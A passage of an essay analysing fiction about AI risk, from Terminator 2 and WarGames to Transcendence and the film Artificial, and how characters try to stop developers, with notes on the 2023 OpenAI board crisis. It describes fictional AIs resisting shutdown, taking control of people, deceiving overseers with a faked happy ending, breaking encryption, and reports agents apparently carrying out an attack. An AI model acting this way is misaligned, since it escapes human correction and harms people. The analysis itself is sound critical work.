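- **Misuse**, in which somebody uses a working AI to do harm. It is largely missing from these four stories, because their machines have stopped taking orders. The fake videos in *Mountainhead* are a much better example.
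- **Competition between developers**, which gives each a reason to cut corners on safety. *Colossus* and Ellison's story both have rival governments, but neither follows a developer who skips a test because a rival is about to finish first.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer correct the system or turn it off. The humanoids, Colossus and AM all fit. HAL doesn't quite, because one man in the right room can still disconnect it.

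Sledge's case also shows that preventing misuse can conflict with keeping control. He feared misuse, so he stopped anyone from changing the machine, and lost control of it as a result. Forbin's sealed computer has the same problem. Both men underestimated how hard it is to design a machine that keeps out criminals and spies but still lets its developer correct a mistake.

Sledge's way of building machines is more dated than his mistake. He gives the humanoids one written rule, and they follow it with total consistency. The developers of current AI models also write instructions, but much of the models' behaviour comes from training, so nobody can simply read the models' goals in those instructions. The same is true of the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*. In a much older story, Victor Frankenstein likewise cannot know what goals his second creature would have, and he refuses to finish it.

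### Human machines and sudden disasters

Some critics think even the better stories teach the wrong lesson, because they make the machine too human and the disaster too sudden. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) set out to address the gap between familiar figures such as the killer robot and the realistic near-term effects of AI. They interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works.

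The complaint that stories make machines too human applies to AM, which has a grudge and a sense of humour. It applies less obviously to HAL, whose body is a spaceship, but HAL's gentle voice leads viewers to wonder whether it is lying or afraid, when it would be more useful to ask what orders it has. *From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) objects to the "Frankenstein model", in which humans and machines struggle for domination, and proposes Kafka's novel *The Trial* as an alternative. It argues that generative AI gives people more choices but less influence over how meaning is made, which can happen without anyone being conquered.

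The danger in these stories is sudden partly because a plot about intervention needs a turning point that an audience can recognise. Colossus supplies one when it announces its discovery of Guardian and then fires a missile. The real incident of July 2026 was harder to see. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. Williamson's story is more realistic in this respect, because his humanoids arrive with a free trial and a contract, which most of the town signs.

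There is also a case for the alarming stories. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the novelist Chen Qiufan, who thinks speculative fiction can warn readers and encourage empathy and deep thinking. The article acknowledges that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful applications of AI. That is a real drawback, but it would be an odd reason for novelists to write only about the most likely outcomes.

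Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, is much more hostile to literal readings of such fiction, which she argues are damaging the world. She traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction. In her view, AI scientists had seduced Kubrick with a story of their own when he made *2001*. She may be right about where the idea came from, but a fear that began in fiction can still be justified, and Russell's argument about badly specified goals doesn't depend on fiction.

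### Hermann's argument: the machine is a metaphor

In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who specialises in science fiction, treats fictional AI as part of a wider body of stories that shape research, public acceptance and political decisions. She reads *Ex Machina* as a story about suppression and deception in a male-dominated setting. If she is right, a viewer who comes away worried about robots like Ava has missed much of the film's point.

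She develops the idea in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024). She argues that Skynet and the machine ruler of *The Matrix* represent totalitarian and exploitative systems in which dissent is impossible. Her best evidence is the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, which replaces the human rulers of Aldous Huxley's novel with an AI called Indra. The AI is a modern way to depict an oppressive system that was already in the story. She suspects that a new film of *The Trial* would also turn Kafka's court into an inscrutable AI.

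Fictional AI can still help us think about technology. Hermann says it can express real fears of uncontrolled development as well as wider worries about power. But if a writer chose the machine to represent a government, its speed, cruelty and indifference may reflect what people fear about governments rather than how software behaves, which is a good reason not to treat the plot as a forecast.

"With Folded Hands" supports her argument surprisingly well. Stoddard reads the humanoids as a symbol of the socialist state, which explains why Williamson spends so much time on property transfers and bankruptcy. Williamson gave a more personal account in a 1991 interview. He said that as a small child on a remote ranch in Mexico, he was kept in a crib too long because the surroundings terrified his mother, and he felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. He was certain that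 this feeling had gone into the story, and it explains the forbidden kitchen better than the socialist reading does.

But Williamson also said that he was thinking about well-intentioned inventions that might have disastrous results in the long run, with the atomic bomb fresh in his mind. The metaphors explain Underhill's misery, but the literal reading is needed to explain why Sledge cannot end it. Officials in an oppressive state can take bribes, lose their nerve or change sides, and an anxious mother can learn to trust her child. Sledge faces a single brain that has no interests he could appeal to and runs on a rule he made unchangeable.

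## How does a warning from the future reach the developer?

Sledge and Forbin each understood what they had built only once it was running. Anyone who warned them earlier would have been guessing. A writer can avoid this problem by bringing back a character from the future who has lived through the catastrophe and remembers the date. This knowledge, which nobody has in real life, gives the intervener a reason to go to extremes and spares the writer from showing how anyone could have worked out the danger in advance.

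The traveller still has to convince a developer who hasn't seen the future, and whether that would help depends on the story's rules for time travel.

### Fixed, changeable and repeated pasts

Under a *fixed timeline* there is one past and nobody can alter it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013) distinguishes changing the past from participating in it. A traveller can visit and help cause past events, but whatever he does was always part of what happened. He cannot move even a speck of dust that lay still on the day he visits.

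The American philosopher David Lewis gives the best-known defence of such stories in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). He imagines a man called Tim who hates his grandfather, a munitions dealer who died in bed in 1957. Tim travels back to 1920, buys a rifle and practises. One day in 1921 he waits in a rented room while Grandfather walks towards him, twenty yards away. There is no wind and the door is locked. By any ordinary standard Tim can kill him, but he cannot, because Grandfather lived until 1957 and there is only one 1921.

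Lewis answers that "can" always refers to some set of facts, which depends on the context. The killing is compatible with the facts about Tim's rifle, aim and mood, but not with a larger set that includes Grandfather's death in 1957. "Tim can kill Grandfather" and "Tim can't kill Grandfather" are therefore both true, because they refer to different sets of facts. Tim fails, in Lewis's phrase, "for some commonplace reason", such as a jammed gun, so no guardian of time has to stop him.

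The same argument applies with a developer in Grandfather's place. Suppose a traveller visits Forbin from a future in which Colossus rules. The traveller can persuade Forbin not to finish the machine in the ordinary sense, since he has the facts and Forbin already has doubts. But he can't do so relative to the fact that Forbin did finish it, so something ordinary will go wrong. Forbin might take him for a Soviet agent, or believe him and decide to build the machine more carefully. The traveller might even give Forbin the idea for it.

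Philosophers have raised several objections to this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Vihvelin thinks Tim cannot kill Grandfather, because it is never true that he might have succeeded if he had tried. Horwich accepts that one jammed gun is unremarkable, but if travellers kept trying, unconnected accidents would have to stop them every time, so he concludes that time travel is extremely unlikely. Nicholas Smith replies that these runs of accidents appear only in stories that assume unlikely coincidences from the start. More recently, Smith (2026), in *On Lewis's Way Out*, asks whether Lewis's move is rightly called a solution to the grandfather paradox. Horwich's objection also applies to storytelling, since an author whose hero fails again and again needs something to explain all the failures.

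Under a *changeable timeline*, an act in the past produces a different future. If there is only one past, this is a contradiction, because the developer both builds and does not build the machine in the same year. Writers can avoid the contradiction by allowing several timelines. Some philosophers accept that as changing the past, but Smith argues that the traveller only avoids the original past by going to a different version, and leaves the original unchanged. If Smith is right, a successful mission saves people in another timeline but does nothing for those who sent the traveller, whose own world is still in ruins.

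In a *repeated loop*, the traveller relives the same stretch of time repeatedly, and only he remembers the earlier attempts, as in the familiar example of the comedy *Groundhog Day* (1993). This is a changeable timeline with retries, and it is the only kind of warning plot that lets the traveller experiment.

### Sarah Connor goes to kill Miles Dyson

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) fits a fixed timeline. Skynet, a military AI at war with the surviving humans in 2029, sends a machine disguised as a man back in time to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress, before she can give birth to John, the future leader of the human resistance. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese dies, and Sarah crushes the machine in a factory press. She is pregnant with Reese's child, John, so Skynet's attempt to prevent his birth has caused it.

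In *Terminator 2*, which takes place mostly in 1995, Cameron lets his characters hope for a better future. Sarah is in a secure hospital because of her violent efforts to prevent the war. She knows that Skynet will become self-aware on 29 August 1997 and start a nuclear war when its creators try to deactivate it. Her doctor and her son, John, think she is deluded. Skynet sends the T-1000, a shape-shifting machine, to kill John, and the resistance sends a reprogrammed Terminator, the same model as in the first film, to guard him. The Terminator has to obey John, who forbids it to kill anyone, and they get Sarah out of the hospital. She questions the machine and learns that the developer is Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne whose new processor will make Skynet possible.

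Sarah plans to escape to Mexico, but after a nightmare about the bombs she takes a rifle and drives to Dyson's house. He is working at his computer, with his wife and small son at home. Her first shot misses because the boy's remote-controlled truck bumps Dyson's foot and he bends down, which is the kind of commonplace reason for failure that Lewis describes. She follows him inside, wounds him and stands over him with a pistol while his family pleads with her. She has behaved much like the machine that hunted her in 1984, but she cannot bring herself to fire.

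John arrives with the Terminator and has it show Dyson what it is. The Terminator cuts and peels the skin from its forearm, exposing a metal hand. Dyson has seen a hand exactly like it in his company's laboratory and has spent years trying to understand the technology that came with it, so he knows better than anyone that no engineer in 1995 could have made this one.

The Terminator then tells Dyson what his work will lead to. Dyson protests that they are judging him for things he hasn't done yet, and asks how he was supposed to know. The question is fair, but instead of answering it, Sarah makes a speech about men who create nothing but death, until John asks her to be more constructive. Dyson offers to leave Cyberdyne and destroy his research. When the Terminator explains that this won't be enough while the company still has the technology, Dyson agrees to take them there that night. They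 collect the old parts and set explosives. Police storm the building and shoot Dyson. As he dies, he holds the trigger long enough for everyone else to get out, and the explosion destroys the laboratory.

Dyson gives in faster than any other developer discussed so far. He is ambitious, but unlike Nathan Bateman, he has not already considered and accepted the end of humanity, so the warning is new to him. He could also hardly convince himself later that he had imagined the hand, because his wife and son have just seen it too.

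The T-1000 pursues the others to a steel mill, where they tip it into molten metal. John throws in the hand and chip from 1984. The surviving Terminator says its own chip could also serve as a basis for Skynet, so Sarah lowers the Terminator into the vat. Cameron filmed an ending with Sarah as an old woman in a peaceful future, but dropped it. In the version he released, she drives along a dark road, hopeful and unsure. The later films and the television series about her bring the war back in some form.

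### Why Dyson's consent is not enough

Cyberdyne salvaged the chip and hand of the first Terminator, and Dyson developed his processor by studying them. The processor led to Skynet, which later built the Terminator and sent it back to 1984, so the chip's design has no original inventor.

Lewis calls this a *causal loop*, a closed chain of causes in which some links run forwards in time and others backwards. It differs from a repeated loop because nobody has to relive anything. In Lewis's example, a man learns how to build a time machine from his older self, who knows only because he heard it from his own older self when he was younger. Memory and conversation explain every step, but nothing explains where the information came from. Lewis finds this strange but not impossible, since most people already accept that something has no cause, whether it is God, the Big Bang or the decay of a single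 atom.

Because of the loop, the danger lies partly in what Dyson knows and partly in the parts in Cyberdyne's vault. If he resigned or Sarah shot him, the company could still give the parts to another engineer. She would also lose the man who could take her to them if she shot him. Sarah therefore needs Dyson alive and on her side, quite apart from whether killing him would be wrong.

The loop is hard to reconcile with a future that people can change. If the timeline is fixed, no explosion at Cyberdyne can prevent Skynet. If Sarah has broken the loop, the old parts came from a future that will never happen, and the plot needs a second timeline to explain them. In that timeline, somebody presumably built Skynet more slowly, without wreckage from the future to copy. The chip was then only a shortcut, and destroying it would delay the next developer by years without making Skynet impossible.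 Cameron doesn't raise this difficulty, but it affects how much Dyson's death achieves.

### The 117th attempt

*Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* premiered at a festival in September 2025 and opened in American cinemas in February 2026. Its traveller has had far more practice than Sarah but makes much less progress. Matthew Robinson wrote the draft in 2017. After the director, Gore Verbinski, read it in 2020, the two reworked the AI and the traveller's past.

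At 10:10 one night, a man wearing plastic and wires bursts into a Norms diner in Los Angeles and announces that he has come from the future to stop an AI from ending the world. The film never names him. Tallerico, in *Good Luck Have Fun Don't Die Sam Rockwell Gore Verbinski Film Review*, calls him "kinda the anti-Terminator", the sort of person people ignore when he shouts about the apocalypse on a street corner. According to Zumpe (2026) in *Movie review*, he offers as proof that he knows the customers' names, strengths and flaws, and can predict what they will do. He also tells them that the device on his body is a bomb, though it is really his time machine.

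He has made this speech many times. Zumpe counts this night as the 117th, and Loud and Clear Reviews' *Gore Verbinski on Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* likewise reports 116 earlier speeches. Verbinski's remark in Filmmaker's *Trying to Make a Psychotic Opera* that the man has "been there 117 times" could mean the same. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die Ending Explained and Dissected* (2026) first counts 117 earlier attempts, but later calls this one the 117th.

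The man thinks some combination of customers will succeed, but he doesn't know which. If the diner held forty people and he needed seven of them, there would be more than 18 million possible teams, and 117 attempts would cover almost none of them. So he has to learn from each failure, and he has learned a lot about the obstacles. He knows, for instance, that something will attack the group at a certain point, and that on earlier nights it has been anything from trained mercenaries to a million rats.

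The man leaves with seven people. Susan has lost her son in a school shooting and bought a clone of him that repeats advertisements. Mark and Janet are teachers whose pupils, hypnotised by their phones, have attacked them. Scott drives for Uber, and Bob and Marie have only minor parts. The man at first rejects Ingrid, a party entertainer with a painful allergy to electronics, but then changes his mind. They have to reach a house a few blocks away, where a nine-year-old boy is building the AI. In Script Magazine's *Rage, Rockwell, and Why Subtlety Was Never the Point*, Robinson says he was free to write a character with no time for subtlety because the man is exhausted and has only two hours.

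The traveller believes that AI will arise in every timeline, so instead of stopping the boy, he wants to install a safety protocol from the future before the machine becomes sentient. He carries the protocol on a flash drive. This is a far milder demand than the one Dyson faced, and a developer who would never destroy his work might well agree to make it safer. But the plan also depends on the protocol working. The traveller has learned about the route to the house from his earlier failures, but he has never got far enough to try the protocol.

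Police shoot Bob outside the diner, and a masked gunman kills Marie. Mark and Janet stay behind and use a device that disables electronics to hold off a crowd of hypnotised teenagers. At the house, the boy's father kills Scott with a cooking thermometer, and the traveller shoots the father. The mother then confesses that she was paid to play the part. In a hidden room, the boy sits on a mountain of cables, typing. Susan recognises him as a clone. Bui explains in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die's Cliffhanger Ending Was Intentional* that the AI had already become sentient. It was using the boy to upgrade itself, and it had sent the gunmen and the teenagers.

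So the group has come to influence a developer who is no longer in charge, and the turning point has passed without their noticing. The discovery also supplies the explanation that Horwich's argument requires, since one opponent has been arranging the traveller's many different failures.

Robotic toys capture Susan and the traveller and stab the traveller in the chest. Ingrid, who had turned back because of her allergy, forces her way to the machine with blood running from her nose. The AI shows her a virtual world and reveals that the traveller is her son. He grew up with her in a bunker, and one day he slipped out to see a sunrise, which led an AI drone to her, and the drone killed her. The AI tells her she can spare him this life by escaping into virtual reality. She refuses and plugs in the drive.

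Everything then goes right, as Mark and Janet turn up alive and the teenagers are cheerful and free. The traveller finds this too perfect, apologises to Ingrid and sets off his device. After he has gone, Ingrid realises the AI has put them in a simulation. An ambulance takes her away, and the boy, holding a pug, wishes her good luck in the words of the title. Back in the diner, the traveller walks straight up to an Ingrid who has never met him, steals her fries and explains his new plan to use rats to infect the whole world with her allergy. She is baffled but smiles a little as he begins speech number 118.

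It is unclear when the simulation begins. Bui asked whether it might already be under way when a giant animal made of smaller animals appears in the street, and Verbinski replied, "what's a simulation and what's a timeline?" In either case, retries can't solve the traveller's problem, because if the AI can fake a happy ending, he cannot judge his safety protocol by how well things seem to be going. Similarly, Underhill could not judge the humanoids by how content their patients were.

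### What Verbinski said he meant

In his interview with Filmmaker, Verbinski says that his AI villain demands that people like it, which he finds more disturbing than a wish to kill them. He did not want another killing machine like HAL. Developers have used AI to study what keeps people on their devices, including what they hate, and he expects our worst attributes to end up in its source code. He also thinks of AI as a child whom people are damaging.

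Verbinski takes this further in Bui's *Gore Verbinski's Apocalyptic Warning Against AI*, complaining that everyone talks about what AI is doing to us and nobody talks about what we are doing to it in its formative years. His example is executives who keep adjusting how sycophantic their chatbots are, which he compares to binding a child's feet. He says of the ending that there is "still more work to be done". He likes the idea that Ingrid's disease might be the cure, and he calls forced abstinence interesting but admits it would be challenging to carry out.

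These comments don't fit well with the traveller's first plan. If the trouble with the AI is its upbringing, a protocol that somebody plugs in during the last few minutes is one more hasty adjustment. An intervention based on Verbinski's diagnosis would start years earlier, with what companies reward their systems for doing, and a man with two hours and a flash drive couldn't attempt it. The allergy plan does address the dependence on devices that Verbinski worries about, but it gives up on the developer and inflicts headaches and nosebleeds on several billion people without their consent.

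### A century of corrections and a rival machine

In the Japanese animated series *Vivy: Fluorite Eye's Song* (2021), a scientist named Matsumoto sends an AI program back a century from 2161, as machines massacre people around him. He sends it to Vivy, a robot who sings in a theme park. The program, also called Matsumoto, has a list of events that will speed up the development of AI, and it wants her to alter them. She doubts the program until events prove it right. Over the following decades, they save a politician from assassins, keep a falling space hotel from killing people on the ground, and shut down an island factory run by AIs.

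The massacre still begins in 2161. The Archive, a network that links the world's AIs, has concluded that humans depend on machines so heavily that they have stopped advancing, and that AIs should take their place. None of the corrections addressed that dependence. But the Archive has also noticed that Vivy composed a song of her own, and it leaves the decision to her. If she sings it, every AI will shut down. She cannot bring herself to sing, and people die. The scientist sends her back to the start of the attack to try again. This time she sings, and the AIs shut down, including Vivy. A short last scene shows her awake again.

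In *Terminator Zero* (2024), an animated series by Mattson Tomlin, the developer needs no warning because he has come from the future himself. Malcolm Lee, a scientist in Tokyo in 1997, knows that Skynet is about to attack, though at first he speaks of nightmares. He builds a rival AI, Kokoro, to protect people from Skynet, but hesitates to connect it to the world because he cannot be sure what it will do. He spends much of the series shut in with it, arguing about whether humanity deserves to survive. Meanwhile, a Terminator comes to kill him, and a resistance soldier, Eiko, comes from 2022 to protect him, though she has little reason to trust any machine.

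When Skynet launches its missiles, Malcolm gives Kokoro control. Kokoro saves Japan from the missiles, then uses the country's household robots to take charge of the population. Malcolm dies, and the season ends with Kokoro still in power. Netflix cancelled the series, so its audience never learns whether he was right. In Tomlin's version of time travel, which follows Smith's view quite closely, a traveller who goes back starts a new timeline and cannot rescue the one she left.

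### Proof, demands and the choice to kill

| Story | Proof | Demand | Killing or persuading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* | A metal hand like the one in the developer's laboratory | Stop, and destroy everything | Sarah tries to kill Dyson; the Terminator's evidence persuades him | Dyson dies destroying the work |
| *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* | Knowledge of the customers' lives | Make the AI safe | The traveller threatens his recruits; the boy is beyond persuasion | The AI fakes a success |
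| *Vivy* | Predictions that come true | Alter a series of events | Vivy mostly rescues people; there is no single developer to address | The attack comes anyway, and a song ends it |
| *Terminator Zero* | The developer's own memory | None: he chooses to build a rival | A Terminator tries to kill Malcolm; Malcolm tries to persuade Kokoro | The rival saves Japan and rules it |

The metal hand is much better evidence than the traveller's knowledge of the diner. It shows Dyson that the machine comes from the future and connects it to his own research. The traveller's knowledge of a stranger's secrets shows only that he has somehow been watching her, and in a city where everyone relies on their phone, he could do that more easily without time travel. Walton's evidence for Victor's story also left room for other explanations.

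Malcolm has the best proof but the hardest decision, because his certainty that Skynet will attack doesn't extend to Kokoro, which did not exist in the future he remembers. Any traveller who changes something has this problem, since each change makes his knowledge of the future less reliable. It matters least when he wants the work destroyed. If he wants the developer to make the machine safe or build a better one, he has to predict how a new machine will behave, and his memories cannot help him do that.

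Skynet repeatedly tries assassination and fails. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor also tries to kill the developer, Miles Dyson, but she can't bring herself to shoot a frightened man with a family. James Cameron's plot makes her failure lucky, because Dyson, once persuaded, gets her into the Cyberdyne building. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, killing the boy would presumably achieve little, since he is a clone and the AI behind him is already active.

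### What certainty leaves out

Once Dyson accepts that the Terminator comes from the future, he no longer has to ask whether Skynet will attack, because the machine comes from a world where the attack happened. In real life, a listener can confirm that the person warning them is honest and knows the subject, and the forecast may still be wrong. It rests on test results, arguments and comparisons with other technologies, and usually another honest expert has looked at the same material and is less worried.

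Uncertainty also changes what someone can reasonably demand. Suppose Sarah had thought there was a one in ten chance that Dyson's processor would lead to nuclear war. That would be ample reason to beg him to stop, or to make Cyberdyne explain where it got the chip. But if she shot him, there would be a nine in ten chance that she had killed a man whose work was harmless. A tenth of the three billion deaths she foresees would outweigh his life only if she had estimated the risk correctly and killing him would remove it. In *Terminator 2* it would not have, because the parts would still be in the vault. Time travel lets a writer establish the risk without Sarah having to estimate it, and an audience that already knows she is right about the danger may not ask whether killing Dyson would remove it.

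Even a warning that works can make the warner look foolish. If the explosion at Cyberdyne prevents the war, 30 August 1997 is an ordinary Saturday. The police have a ruined laboratory and a dead engineer, and Sarah has melted down all the evidence that could have explained them.

At the beginning of *Terminator 2*, before the Terminator finds her, Sarah Connor's situation is closest to that of someone giving a warning in real life. She has told her doctor, Silberman, what will happen and when, but she has no metal hand to show him as proof, and she has a record of violence. A deluded woman could have told him the same story with the same conviction, so given the evidence he has, he is not being stupid when he keeps her locked up. He learns that she was right during her escape, when he watches the T-1000 walk through a barred gate.

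## How do colleagues, friends and officials try to stop the project?

Most characters who try to stop the project have no knowledge from the future. They must decide how much they are entitled to do based on a bad test result, years of knowing the developer, or only a strong suspicion. Some talk, while others call a board meeting, sabotage the launch or shoot.

### Persuading a developer who has given up

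In John Badham's *WarGames*, the American military tests its missile crews by ordering a launch without telling them it is a drill, and 22% of the officers fail to turn their keys. McKittrick, a computer expert at the command that watches for attacks on North America (NORAD), uses this result to argue for replacing the officers with the WOPR, a computer that constantly simulates nuclear war.

David Lightman, a Seattle schoolboy looking for unreleased computer games, dials into the WOPR by accident. He logs in with the password Joshua, the name of the developer's dead son. While his friend Jennifer watches, he chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side, and for a few minutes NORAD's screens show a Soviet attack. David hangs up, but the computer keeps playing. The FBI arrests him, and he escapes after McKittrick refuses to believe that the game is still running.

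He and Jennifer track down Stephen Falken, the developer, who lives under another name on an island in Oregon while the world thinks he is dead. Falken believes them but refuses to help. He has lost his wife and son, thinks nuclear war is inevitable, and is glad to live near a target because he will die quickly. He shows them a film about dinosaurs and says that extinction is natural. He says a call to NORAD might gain humanity a few years, but no more.

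In *WarGames*, Falken doesn't dispute any of the facts, so more proof would be useless. David instead attacks his indifference and asks what he last cared about. The teenagers leave, apparently beaten, and are looking for a boat when Falken arrives in a helicopter to take them to NORAD. The film never shows him changing his mind, so it is hard to say what someone trying to stop a real project could learn from the scene, except that an argument may persuade someone after the conversation has ended.

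In *WarGames*, the screens at NORAD show a massive Soviet strike. Falken tells General Beringer that it is a simulation and asks him whether such an attack makes any sense. Beringer holds back his missiles, and staff at the bases that should have been destroyed answer the telephone. He holds back much as 22% of the missile commanders did in an earlier drill, and McKittrick had computers replace the commanders to prevent such refusals.

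The WOPR then starts working out the launch codes itself. The technicians are afraid to switch it off, because the silos would respond as if NORAD had been destroyed and fire their missiles. David makes it play noughts and crosses against itself. After a long run of draws, it simulates its nuclear war plans, finds that none produces a winner, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

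David's break-in is the part of the film that worried President Reagan, but the ending is stranger. Sledge could not alter his humanoids at all, whereas the WOPR can still learn, and it learns what Falken had never managed to teach it, that some games can't be won. It doesn't come to care about people. It stops only because it finds no way to win, and it would have launched if a single plan had ended in an American victory.

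### Shooting the developer

In Wally Pfister's *Transcendence* (2014), the AI researcher Will Caster says that his wife Evelyn wants to change the world, while he wants to understand it first. After he gives a lecture, a member of the anti-technology group RIFT shoots him. On the same day, other members attack AI laboratories and kill many of the researchers. Their leader, Bree, once worked for a scientist who copied a monkey's mind into a computer, and she turned against the research because she came to believe that the copy was screaming.

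Will survives the wound, but the bullet carried polonium and he has about a month to live. Evelyn and their friend Max Waters use the month to copy his mind into a computer. Soon after Will's body dies, the copy asks for more processing power and internet access. Max doubts that it is Will and wants to shut it down. Evelyn throws him out and connects the copy to the internet just before RIFT arrives.

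RIFT's attempt to prevent a superintelligence led to the creation of one. Before the shooting, Will had a laboratory, colleagues and plenty of time. The shooting left the work to his grieving wife, who had a deadline, and RIFT's other attacks killed many of the people who might have told her to stop. Nobody in RIFT seems to have considered what the people closest to Will would do next.

Over the next two years, the copy builds a data centre under a desert town. It invents machines too small to see, which heal the sick and let it control the people it has healed. Alarmed, the government joins forces with RIFT, and Max, now on RIFT's side, writes a virus. Evelyn, now frightened too, agrees to carry it. During an attack on the centre, an explosion fatally wounds her, and Bree threatens to kill Max unless Will uploads the virus. He uploads it along with Evelyn's mind, and shows her that he had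 been restoring forests and rivers, as she had always hoped to. Both of them die. The virus shuts down the internet and electricity worldwide, but in the last scene Max notices that a few of the tiny machines still work in the couple's garden.

Pfister suggests that the copy really was Will and meant well, which would make the second intervention a mistake like the first. But the copy could take over his patients' bodies, and nobody could have stopped him if his intentions had changed. Even someone who fully trusted his motives could want to take that power away from him.

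### A killing refused

The assassins in *Transcendence* are people an audience can easily condemn, but in "Death Benefit", a 2014 episode of *Person of Interest*, the heroes themselves have to consider assassination.

Harold Finch built the Machine, an AI that watches everyone in America for signs of terrorism. It also picks up ordinary violent crimes, which the government ignores. For each one, it sends Finch a social security number without explanation, so he and his partner John Reese, a former CIA agent, have to find out whether the person will be a victim or a killer. One number belongs to Roger McCourt, a congressman. They protect him and discover that he is helping a company called Decima obtain the government's surveillance data for a rival AI, Samaritan. Finch tries to talk him out of it and fails.

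Finch, Reese and their colleague Sameen Shaw come to suspect that the Machine has sent them the number because it wants McCourt dead. Shaw thinks they should kill him. They have a stronger case than RIFT had for killing Will, because they know exactly what McCourt is about to do and Samaritan will serve people who already murder their opponents. Finch refuses. He built the Machine to save lives, and if it now wants murders, he wants no further part in its work. They leave McCourt alive, and Samaritan gets a trial run in New York. Its operators first ask it to find Finch.

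Within three episodes of Finch's refusal to let Reese fire, Samaritan is permanently online and the team is in hiding. By the end of the series in 2016, the team has destroyed Samaritan with a virus, but Root, a hacker who speaks for the Machine, has died, and Reese dies in the final battle. A viewer could reasonably conclude that Finch should have let Reese fire.

But Decima did not depend on McCourt alone. It had secretly built up a violent anti-surveillance group, and it used a bombing blamed on that group to frighten officials into switching Samaritan on permanently. Killing McCourt might only have delayed this. Finch's evidence was also weaker than it looks in hindsight, because the Machine had given him a number without a message, and he had to guess what it wanted. If he had killed McCourt on that guess, he would have been obeying an AI he couldn't question, which is what he feared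 Samaritan would make everyone else do.

### Spoiling the launch

In the last episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* (2019), the developers discover the danger themselves. Richard Hendricks's company, Pied Piper, is about to launch a network that uses AI to make itself more efficient. After Richard notices a tiny discrepancy in a text message, he and his engineer Gilfoyle work out that the AI has learned to get round encryption, and that it could eventually break into bank accounts, power grids and nuclear launch systems. Gilfoyle checks this by having it break into a colleague's Tesla.

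They decide to fail in public, so badly that nobody will want to copy them. If they only cancelled the launch, rivals would wonder why and might build the same thing. Dinesh, another engineer, asks the others to keep him away from the launch because he doesn't trust himself to give up a fortune. Then an employee who doesn't know the plan nearly ruins it by repairing the deliberate fault, and Dinesh has to help put the fault back. When the network goes live, phones give off a sound that attracts rats, which pour into the streets, and the company collapses.

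This is the cleanest success of any intervention here, but it depends on unusual conditions. The danger shows up in a test before the launch, the few people who understand it agree within hours, and all of them are willing to look foolish and must keep the secret forever. In a documentary set ten years later, Richard is teaching ethics at Stanford. He offers to show the film crew the original program but can't find the drive he kept it on.

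### *Artificial* and the vote against Sam Altman

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* dramatises an attempt to remove a real developer. It premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and opens in American cinemas on 25 December. Until then, the public will know its plot only from reviews, which outline the ending.

Simon Rich's script begins in Toronto in 2003, when the 17-year-old Ilya Sutskever (Yura Borisov) walks in on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance). According to Infobae, Hinton gives him a paper to study, and he soon returns having understood what took Hinton five years to grasp. At this first meeting, Hinton asks him whether he has considered the link between knowledge and patience, and TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* treats the question as the key to Sutskever's tragedy. They go to Google together, but Sutskever wants to move faster. Altman (Andrew Garfield)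 and Elon Musk (Ike Barinholtz) recruit him for OpenAI, despite Hinton's reservations.

The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* describes how Altman's charm keeps Sutskever from noticing that Altman is gathering power, rushing to make money from ChatGPT and ignoring warning signs. Sutskever loses faith when a model invents a false situation to reach its goal. He persuades the board to dismiss Altman for "deceptive and dangerous practices" and replace him with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Altman soon returns, which surprises only Sutskever.

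Sutskever is both a developer and one of the people who try to stop the project. Hinton's warning reaches him while he can still act on it, but he is too excited to listen. By the time he agrees with Hinton, he has given Altman the power to decide. He fits Haynes's type of the helpless scientist almost exactly.

Several critics loved *Artificial*. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, called it "Brilliant. And scary" and thought it made a strong case that personality and ego shape how AI enters the world. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found it both exhilarating and despairing. The A.V. Club was less enthusiastic, giving it a B in *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026).

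ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) objects most sharply, complaining that the script reduces Sutskever to a function and makes the moral questions black and white. Albergotti's *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama* (2026), which judges only the trailer, says reality was more interesting than a Bond film. The charge of simplification matters for a story about intervention because Guadagnino's Sutskever is incapable of lying and his Altman lies easily, so the audience never has to decide whom to believe, as the board members did.

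### What people have established about the real crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman at a virtual meeting on 17 November 2023, and his co-founder Greg Brockman quit in protest (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft announced that it had hired them both. Altman was chief executive again four days after his removal, according to Good Morning America.

Guadagnino is right to put Sutskever at the centre. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirms under oath that he wrote a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had already told the independent directors this, and one or all of them had asked him for supporting screenshots. Republic World reports that in May 2026 he testified, in a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati. His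 testimony establishes what he believed and told the board, but not that every accusation was true.

The film's claim about dangerous practices has weaker support. In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the dismissal had no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. 9to5Mac (2024) reported that WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal, attributed it to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

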